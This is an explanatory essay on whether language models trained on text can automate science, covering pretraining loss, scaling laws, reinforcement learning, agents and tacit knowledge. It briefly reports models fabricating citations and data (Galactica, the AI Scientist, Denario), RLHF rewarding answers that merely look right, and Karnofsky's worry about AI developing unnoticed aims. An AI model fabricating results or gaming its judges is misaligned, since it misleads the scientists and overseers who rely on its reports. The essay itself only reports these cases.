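# Large language models and the automation of science: what training on text can and cannot supply

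## What automating science would mean, and how language models are trained

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks, very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then usually train them further for particular kinds of work. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and scientists use them to write code, search the literature and draft proofs. Some researchers expect larger and better trained versions to lead to AI that can do everything scientists do, from picking a question to convincing colleagues of the answer. Others think that training on text cannot supply what science needs, or that the time experiments take would limit even very able models, as it limits human scientists.

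### What counts as automating science

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described AI that could automate "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". He called it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It could be a single system or several working together. Karnofsky wanted to avoid arguments about "artificial general intelligence" because he thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

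Karnofsky cared about automating science because new ideas come from people, and the number of people grows slowly. Computers help, but they cannot do everything needed to have and apply new ideas, so people remain the bottleneck. AI that could automate science would remove that bottleneck. Such systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds and work on cheaper, better versions of themselves, which would have more ideas in turn. He expected this loop to produce "explosive" progress. He also feared it, because systems that learn by trial and error might develop aims that their designers neither chose nor noticed. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such AI this century.

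The argument depends heavily on the word "all", because if people must still carry out one necessary step, science can go no faster than they can do it. A program that does a single task very well therefore does not meet the definition, however useful it is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly holds that a predictive model is not an AI scientist merely because its predictions have scientific value, and neither is an LLM that writes a research paper.

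Scientific work includes choosing problems, forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, interpreting the results and persuading other people. The discovery that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers shows how different these jobs can be. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in stomach biopsies and decided they deserved attention, although most doctors believed that nothing could live in so much acid. He and Barry Marshall suspected that the bacteria caused gastritis and ulcers. To test this they had to grow the organism, and they kept failing until the culture plates stayed in the incubator over a holiday weekend in 1982, days longer than usual. They then had to work out whether the bacteria caused the damage or had moved into tissue that something else had damaged. Persuading gastroenterologists took years more, and at one point Marshall drank a culture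 of the bacteria.

Research on AI itself is an unusual case, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating it as typical. Its experiments are computer programs, which often produce a numerical result within hours or days and don't require keeping cells or organisms alive. AI could plausibly take over this field well before it takes over biology. Many forecasts assume that automated AI research will produce better AI, which will then automate the other sciences. Karnofsky thought the explosion was most likely if the systems were at least as good as people at finding ways to make more of them. But the last step needs its own argument, because a system that designs better training runs may still be unable to culture a difficult bacterium or tell which odd observation is worth three years of work.

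### From DENDRAL to Galactica

Attempts to automate parts of science are much older than LLMs. In the mid-1960s, Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that identified unknown organic molecules from their mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. The program generated candidate structures, discarded most of them using rules supplied by chemists, and ranked the rest by how well they explained the spectrum. It became the first "expert system". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that representing knowledge formally and searching through a large space of hypotheses have stayed central to the field.

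BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the late 1970s, searched tables of measurements for combinations of variables that stayed constant. It recovered Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods. That was impressive, but people had already chosen the right variables and collected clean data, which had been most of the difficulty for Kepler.

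A third line of work started from the literature. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and he and others later wrote software to look for such gaps. His fish oil hypothesis came entirely from existing text, but it had to be tested in patients.

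In the 2000s, the "robot scientist" Adam automated the full research cycle in one small area. It generated hypotheses about yeast genetics, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and interpreted the results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that Adam produced knowledge no human had supplied. But engineers had already built its hardware, its assays and its model of the organism, and had defined the set of possible answers.

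LLMs seemed likely to make that preparation unnecessary. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained on tens of millions of papers, textbooks and other scientific documents, as a tool for summarizing research and writing scientific articles. Users quickly got it to produce fluent nonsense with invented references, and Meta took the public demonstration down after three days. Since 2024 several groups have tried to automate the whole research cycle with LLMs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that the developers of two such systems, the AI Scientist and Denario, still documented invented citations and fabricated data in the models then available.

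### What "stepping stone" can mean

People who call LLMs a stepping stone to AI that automates science can mean any of three things. LLMs might *become* that AI with more scale and training. They might form *one part* of it, alongside components such as robots, simulators and separate models of the physical world. Or they might *speed up the research* that leads to a different kind of AI, which would automate science without them.

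Many disputes confuse these claims. Someone who calls LLMs a dead end usually means that they will never become the system that automates science. Even if that is true, LLMs could still write the code and run the experiments that lead to whatever replaces them, perhaps within a few years. Similarly, evidence that LLMs make AI researchers more productive supports the claim about speeding up research, but shows very little about whether an LLM could run a biology department. To become the automating system, LLMs must manage every kind of work that science involves, so a persistent failure at interpreting experiments would count heavily against that claim. It would hardly matter to someone who expects only faster software engineering.

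Karnofsky left all of this open when he sketched how developers might train such AI. He pictured separate AIs learning separate roles, such as writing papers or critiquing designs, with "manager" AIs allocating the work and "judge" AIs rating originality and correctness. He also described a single AI that learns general human abilities from a huge number of examples, including the ability to learn from a textbook, and then learns science about as efficiently as a student. The second approach is closer to what LLM developers have since tried.

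### Learning to predict text

Training begins with cutting text into *tokens*. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which one method keeps "beautiful" and "summer" whole but splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". A common procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side, until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size. Using only whole words as tokens would require an impractically long list and leave no way to handle a word missing from it, while using single letters would make the sequence of tokens for every text several times longer.

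The model takes a sequence of tokens as input and gives every possible token a probability of coming next. Its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, start with random values, so its first predictions are useless. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It does this over trillions of tokens. This stage, called *pretraining*, needs no human labeling because the correct answer is always the next token in the document. To produce text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

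The score that pretraining drives down is the average log loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens scored, and $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token predicted with high confidence adds almost nothing to the loss, while one given a tiny probability adds a lot. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose two models assign the following probabilities to its last three words, each of which is one token.

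| Next token | Model A: probability | Model A: loss | Model B: probability | Model B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 2.00 | | 1.54 |

Raising $e$ to the power of the average gives the *perplexity*, about 7.4 for model A and 4.6 for model B. Model A is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the minimum average number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help. For this reason, Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as directly optimizing a model's ability to compress data.

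Predicting "chocolate" takes little more than statistics about what people like, but predicting the yield that a chemist reports at the end of a procedure might take some chemistry. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much of this scientific knowledge a model acquires as training lowers its loss.

The measure has recently attracted attention because OpenAI's models have improved on it about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that it covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers and training data. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes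 in the text, instead of the number of tokens, fixes the tokenizer problem but not the others.

### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known version comes from work at DeepMind in 2022 on a model called Chinchilla:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (not, as above, the number of tokens scored) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Van Duijn and colleagues give the fitted values as $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss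 of about 1.94 under the formula. Doubling both numbers lowers the loss to about 1.89. Since training requires roughly $6ND$ computation, this small improvement requires four times as much.

Returns diminish predictably, so a company can estimate what a larger run will achieve before paying for it. The law also guides spending. The Chinchilla team found that developers make the best use of a larger training budget by increasing parameters and data in about equal proportion, keeping roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on fewer than two. Developers now often go far past 20, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a larger one that performs as well.

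A scaling law relates training resources to loss, but no comparable formula relates loss to abilities such as designing a good experiment. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size. Critics replied that these jumps may come from the way researchers score the tests. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right 80% of the time, the whole answer is right about 11% of the time. If the model gets each token right 95% of the time, the whole answer is right about 60% of the time. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a jump on the test, and a scientist who needs the entire answer to be right will still experience it as one.

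### Training after pretraining

A pretrained model continues documents. Given a question, it may produce a list of further questions, since web pages often contain such lists. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and then on human preferences. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the LLM so that its answers score well with this second model. Increasingly, another AI makes the comparisons instead of people. The method makes models more helpful and less offensive, but it depends on the quality of the judgments, so a wrong answer that looks right to the judges gets a high score.

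In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries things and shifts toward whatever scores well. In *checkable domains*, of which mathematics and programming are the main examples, a computer can do the scoring without human or AI judgment, by running a program against tests or comparing a result with the known answer. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and two reach the correct answer. A widely used algorithm scores each attempt against the group's average, then makes the steps in the two successes more probable and those in the six failures less so. The model doesn't need to see a worked solution, and it can learn methods that no document in its training data spelled out, provided it finds them by chance often enough to be rewarded.

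Researchers have not settled how much this later training adds. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the relative importance of pretraining and later training as an open question. The answer matters for science because pretraining can use any text, whereas this kind of reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable check, which is not available for a claim about ulcers.

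### Agents, scaffolds and other kinds of data

An *agent* is a model that acts in steps, using tools, through a surrounding program called the *scaffold* or harness. Suppose a biologist asks an agent whether a certain gene is more active in tumor samples. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command to open the data file, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes a statistical test, which the scaffold also runs, and the process continues until the model produces a final answer. The scaffold may also store notes for later and start other agents on parts of the task. The model's parameters usually stay fixed throughout, so whatever the agent finds out exists only in its input and its notes, unless developers later use the record for further training.

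Large language models often train on more than text, partly because their developers have already used most of the text on the internet. Current models also train on images, sound and recordings of computer use, and some related models learn from the movements of robots. Van Duijn and colleagues accordingly use "LLM" for large models of the same general design that process code, images or tool commands as well as language. "Text-trained" still describes the origins of these models and most of their training data, but an argument that assumes a model has seen only words is out of date.

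There are four competing views of what this training can lead to. The first, held by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among others, puts prediction at the center. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, better predictors should lead toward automated science. The second view is that the written record leaves out too much. It draws on the work of the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins on tacit knowledge, the skill that practitioners have but do not or cannot write down. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, hold a third view. They object to the type of learning itself, because predicting what people write is not the same as finding out how the world responds to one's actions.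 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are prominent among those who hold the fourth view, which is that the time needed for experiments and trials will limit the speed of progress however able the models become.

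## The case that better prediction leads to automated science

If Pachocki is right, most of the techniques AI companies use are only "harnessing" what pretraining produces rather than adding abilities of their own. Progress toward automated science would then depend mainly on how fast developers can build better predictors, and pretraining loss would track that progress.

### Why predicting text might require understanding

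Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor as OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2023. He asked listeners to imagine a detective novel whose last page is about to name the culprit. To give the right name a high probability, a reader must follow the clues and the characters' motives. Training rewards only accurate prediction, but a model that tracks motives will predict the name better than one that relies only on how common each name is, so training favors it. Sutskever's general claim was that people and events in the world produce text, and that a good enough predictor has to model them.

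Ilya Sutskever had some early evidence for this argument. In 2017 he, Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although nobody had labeled the reviews that way. The reviewer's opinion affects hundreds of later characters, so keeping track of it improves the network's predictions.

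The same reasoning applies to the chemist's reported yield and to scientific results in general. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2020 that late improvements in loss are especially valuable. Models learn spelling, grammar and common facts early, because these account for most of the avoidable error. The remaining error comes increasingly from harder material, so a small further drop in loss might reflect a large gain in understanding.

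In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the results of neuroscience experiments. They took abstracts of recent papers, wrote altered versions that reported a different result but still read well, and measured which version was more predictable to each model. The models favored the real result 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 human experts. So ordinary text prediction carries information about how experiments turn out. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, which suggests that they were also using the background and methods. Still, choosing between two written outcomes is far easier than deciding which experiment to run.

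### Prediction as compression

Pachocki treats "predictor" and "compressor" as two words for the same thing, and the equivalence is exact. In arithmetic coding, a sender and a receiver have the same model. They start with the interval from 0 to 1, and each token of the message narrows it to a piece whose relative width is the probability the model gave that token. In the "I really like chocolate" example, model B gave the last three words probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.20. The final interval is 0.01 wide, and identifying it takes about $\log_2(1/0.01) = 6.6$ bits. Model A's interval is 0.0025 wide and needs 8.6 bits. Greene notes that arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum on long sequences.

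Compressing data well can take intelligence, because it can require finding the patterns behind the data. A table of the planets' positions on every night for a century takes a lot of space if it is stored number by number. Someone who knows Kepler's laws can store just the laws, the starting positions and some small corrections, and calculate the table from these. Finding such short descriptions is a large part of what theorists do. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took this link between compression and intelligence seriously enough to fund a prize, open since 2006, for compressing an extract of Wikipedia.

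Sutskever developed the idea in a 2023 lecture. Let $C(X)$ be the compressed length of some data $X$. If a compressor finds structure that $X$ and $Y$ share, then

$$C(X, Y) < C(X) + C(Y)$$

and the difference measures how much knowing $X$ helps with $Y$. Now let $X$ be the internet and $Y$ the data from a new scientific problem. A perfect compressor would extract from the internet everything that bears on the problem. But no computer program can be a perfect compressor in this sense, and there is no guarantee that a network trained by small adjustments comes close.

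Experiments give the idea some support. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2023 that Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, could compress patches of photographs to 43% of their original size, against 59% for the image format PNG. The 43% excludes the size of the model itself, which is far larger than the files. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared about thirty public models on twelve benchmarks and found that average scores rose almost in a straight line as the models compressed text better. The models covered a limited range of ability, though, and many curves look straight over a short stretch.

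### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models because he wants developers to agree on shared limits based on it. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematics. He expects more from models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

Raschka reads these as natural logarithms averaged over tokens, so raising $e$ to the power of minus the loss gives an average probability for the correct token. This is 37% for GPT-3.5 ($e^{-0.99}$) and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76. These are geometric averages, and a model may be nearly certain of most tokens and badly wrong about a few. Over 100 tokens, the later model gives the actual text a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 does. At a loss of 0.69, in the middle of Pachocki's range, a model would be as uncertain on average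 as someone guessing a coin toss.

Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. They left out an unreleased model from November, whose loss was 0.732 according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the figures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Starting from that model, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range in two or three months at the new rate, compared with about a year and a half at the old one.

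How far to trust the new rate depends on what caused it. Under the Chinchilla law, adding parameters and data brings diminishing returns, so scaling alone should have made the curve flatter. One possibility is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring many such advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and a new pretrained model in March 2026 used two years of accumulated research at once. The company then had plenty of spare computing power for larger runs. On this account, the curve is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

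*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published in early December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives the loss of the Claude models. Anthropic measures loss on different data from OpenAI, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225, so the loss has fallen about twice as fast since April. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR also sees a speed-up at Anthropic, but a less clear one than at OpenAI. If AI assistance were the main cause, one might expect a similar speed-up at both companies, since both use AI heavily in their research. The catch-up explanation fits the difference better,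 though a few months of data cannot settle the question.

### From loss on code to skill in science

OpenAI measured all of this on a small, fixed sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which could make them look better at prediction in general than they are. Mowshowitz reports that Ord also worried the curve's shape might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the figures may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict, so uncorrected figures would understate progress between those two models.

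Ord's objection about code looks weaker after Ivanov's test of 19 models with public parameters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured their loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only material that appeared after the models' training data ended. The three measures were closely correlated, and his main results hardly depended on which he used. This suggests that OpenAI's choice of code didn't create the trend, though it doesn't show how well the models predict the contents of a laboratory notebook.

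A model could get much better at science with little change in its loss, because loss is an average over all tokens and the tokens that matter most to a scientist are rare. Suppose 20 tokens in a 10,000-token paper state the findings, and a new model raises the probability of each from 10% to 90% while predicting the rest as well as before. That would be a major advance in scientific understanding, but it would lower the paper's average loss by only about 0.004 nats per token. This is a fifth of the amount by which the loss of OpenAI's models on code fell in a typical year before 2026. Better prediction of reference lists alone could easily lower the loss by more.

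This fits Branwen's view that small late gains can hide large advances, but it also means that nobody can infer the advance from the loss alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Without a formula that relates loss to particular skills, Pachocki can only base his expectations for 0.68 to 0.70 on a pattern that people noticed afterward. The optimists' best reply is that the pattern has held so far, since models with much lower loss have repeatedly done things their predecessors could not. This is a reason to expect more new abilities, but it gives little indication of which ones will appear.

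### Whether the text will run out

If ability comes from predicting text, the amount of text may limit it. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032 if training runs kept growing. In a lecture that December, Sutskever compared data to fossil fuel, pointed out that there is only one internet, and said that pretraining as people knew it would end.

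Two years later, the loss of the leading models is still falling, and at OpenAI it is falling faster. Developers have stretched the supply of training text in several ways. One is to train on the same text more than once, and Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes work nearly as well as fresh text. Another is to generate text with earlier models. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, including synthetic textbooks, exercises and code. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of their predecessors lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce nonsense. Later work found that keeping the human text in the training data largely prevents this.

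Training runs have also needed less text than the forecast implied. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. If computation is $6ND$, a run of that size would use about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 41 trillion if a smaller model were trained at 100 tokens per parameter. Both figures are well below 300 trillion. More text alone would have helped little, and better methods seem to have mattered more. The Chinchilla formula, extrapolated far beyond the runs used to fit it, predicts that loss would fall by only about 0.05 as the data grow from 15 trillion tokens to all 300 trillion.

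The total amount of training text is perhaps the wrong measure for science. The internet contains an enormous amount about cooking and football, but a difficult laboratory technique may appear in only thirty papers. Training on those papers repeatedly, or on another model's paraphrases of them, gives a model more practice with their contents but can't add an observation that nobody recorded.

### Loss and later training

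Pachocki's word "harnessing" implies that later training adds relatively little, which is hard to accept without qualification given the record of the past three years. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. o1 and o3 are "reasoning models", which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

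| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Scores rose from 130 to 140.5 across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet with no visible change in loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss usually guarantees a certain minimum level of ability but doesn't limit how far a model can exceed it.

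Trends over time also suggest that capabilities do not closely track pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. At OpenAI, this speed-up happened while pretraining loss was nearly flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward), nostalgebraist adds that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor about a year after OpenAI's, and suspects that Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning later. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, but the capability indices show no matching break in trend. METR researchers suggested a reason in early December. According to Techkoll's summary, models also differ in how well they use a long output to work toward an answer, and progress in that can raise scores while the loss hardly changes.

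Ivanov tried to measure the two contributions. He fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (35% to 75%, allowing for error) came without any improvement in prediction. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies' models, but it suggests that Pachocki is right that prediction matters a great deal, and that better prediction accounts for only about half of the progress.

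### Does reinforcement learning create new ability?

An optimist can accept all of those figures and still argue that pretrained models already had the ability and needed further training only to use it. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported results that could be read this way. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without giving it worked solutions, and the share of problems the model solved from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 16% to 71%. But the model may instead have learned to reason during the reinforcement learning.

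Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to separate these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Large values of $k$, the number of attempts, therefore show which problems a model can solve at all, even if unreliably.

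Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A 40% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises A to 95%, but B drops to zero because correct solutions to it rarely came up in training. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 47.5% and the original 20.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the original will probably solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A.

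This is roughly what Yue and colleagues found across several families of open models, in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as $k$ grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The original models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend that range.

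Critics first objected that correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues had read some of the rare successes on the hardest problems and found valid reasoning behind most of them. Later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues at Microsoft counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. With this stricter count, the trained model came out ahead on recent AIME problems at every value of $k$ up to 1,024. Their result depends on another language model to check the reasoning, and those checks can be wrong.

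Others argued that the training had been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved, even with the most attempts they allowed. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest, and small or absent where it was already strong.

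The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something new comes from an artificial task, where researchers know exactly what the model has seen. Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that alter strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model what each did. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to combine functions it had never seen combined, and had some success with longer chains than it had practiced. Training on examples of correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. So the model had learned a general skill of combining functions, although it had learned the functions themselves in earlier training.

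In late 2025, Charlie Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar dependence on pretraining in small models they trained from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do if the practice problems were just beyond its ability. A model could apply a skill to a new type of story problem if about 1% of its pretraining data had been of that type, but it failed if it had seen almost no such examples. This supports a moderate version of Pachocki's position, that later training can build new skills but only from what the model learned in pretraining. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and companies now spend much more on reinforcement learning than any of these groups could, so the balance between pretraining and later training may be different in the leading models.

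The distinction between creating an ability and making it reliable often matters less to a working scientist than it does in this debate. A mathematician with a proof checker can ask for a thousand attempts and keep one that passes, so even a 1% success rate is useful. A biologist who receives a thousand proposed mechanisms for a disease, ten of them correct, has no quick way to identify those ten and can't feasibly test them all. Raising the success rate from 1% to 60% would transform the biologist's work even if it created no new ability in Yue's sense, but reinforcement learning can't easily achieve this without a quick way to check the answers.

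## The case that the written record leaves out too much

However well a model predicts text, it can learn only what somebody wrote down or what follows from that. Scientific papers report conclusions and enough of the method to make them believable. Their authors mostly leave out failed attempts, the knack that made the equipment work and their private opinions of competitors' results. Critics of the optimistic view argue that scientists constantly rely on this unwritten knowledge, and that training a larger model on the same papers cannot recover it.

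In Luo's experiment, models beat neuroscientists at picking out the real result of a study. The test used abstracts of published papers, which describe experiments that produced something worth reporting. A model could do well on it and still be unable to predict which experiments tend to produce nothing worth reporting, so the result does not rebut the argument that the written record leaves out too much.

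### The laser that nobody could build from papers

Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in 1966 in the sentence "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but couldn't describe the face well enough for a stranger to do it. A chemist may likewise notice that a measurement looks too clean without being able to say why.

Harry Collins observed this in science by following physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970 (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The equipment was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful builders had visited or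 telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory told him that what you publish always shows that you have done it, but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

There was some deliberate secrecy, as that remark suggests, but often the people with working lasers did not know why their lasers worked. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a heavy capacitor connected by a wire to the laser's top electrode. The wire had to be short, because a long one has too much inductance, which slows sudden changes in current. Physicists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down just above the electrode, and their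 lasers could work even if they had never thought about inductance.

Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossible. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

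In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes a later case that took much longer, the measurement of how slowly a sapphire crystal stops ringing after it is set vibrating. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, while Western laboratories never got above about 50 million. A Glasgow group passed 100 million in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian colleague.

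Collins distinguishes several kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists in this way, which pose different problems for AI. Experimenters could publish tricks they now conceal if they had a reason to. Video might convey some of what they have to point at or demonstrate. But scientists can't write down a habit whose importance they haven't noticed, as with the short wire, until the science has advanced enough to explain it. Collins accepts that much tacit knowledge eventually becomes explicit in this way, but he argues that new experiments keep producing more of it, so a model trained on the literature would be weakest on the newest research.

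### How physicists decided to ignore a paper

Collins and Thorne apply the same idea to scientific judgment. Collins had sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the group said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper". But the group recognized it as fringe science and chose not to study it.

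When Collins asked why, they said they had never heard of the journal or the author, who had few scientific accomplishments. The paper and its journal drew on the same small circle of authors and citations. Something about the style was wrong, and the argument resembled old attacks on relativity that physicists had long stopped taking seriously. Collins added that physicists learn what to pay attention to during their training. By the end of a PhD, they take it for granted that a sensitive detector sends its light through a vacuum, and they know which journals to read.

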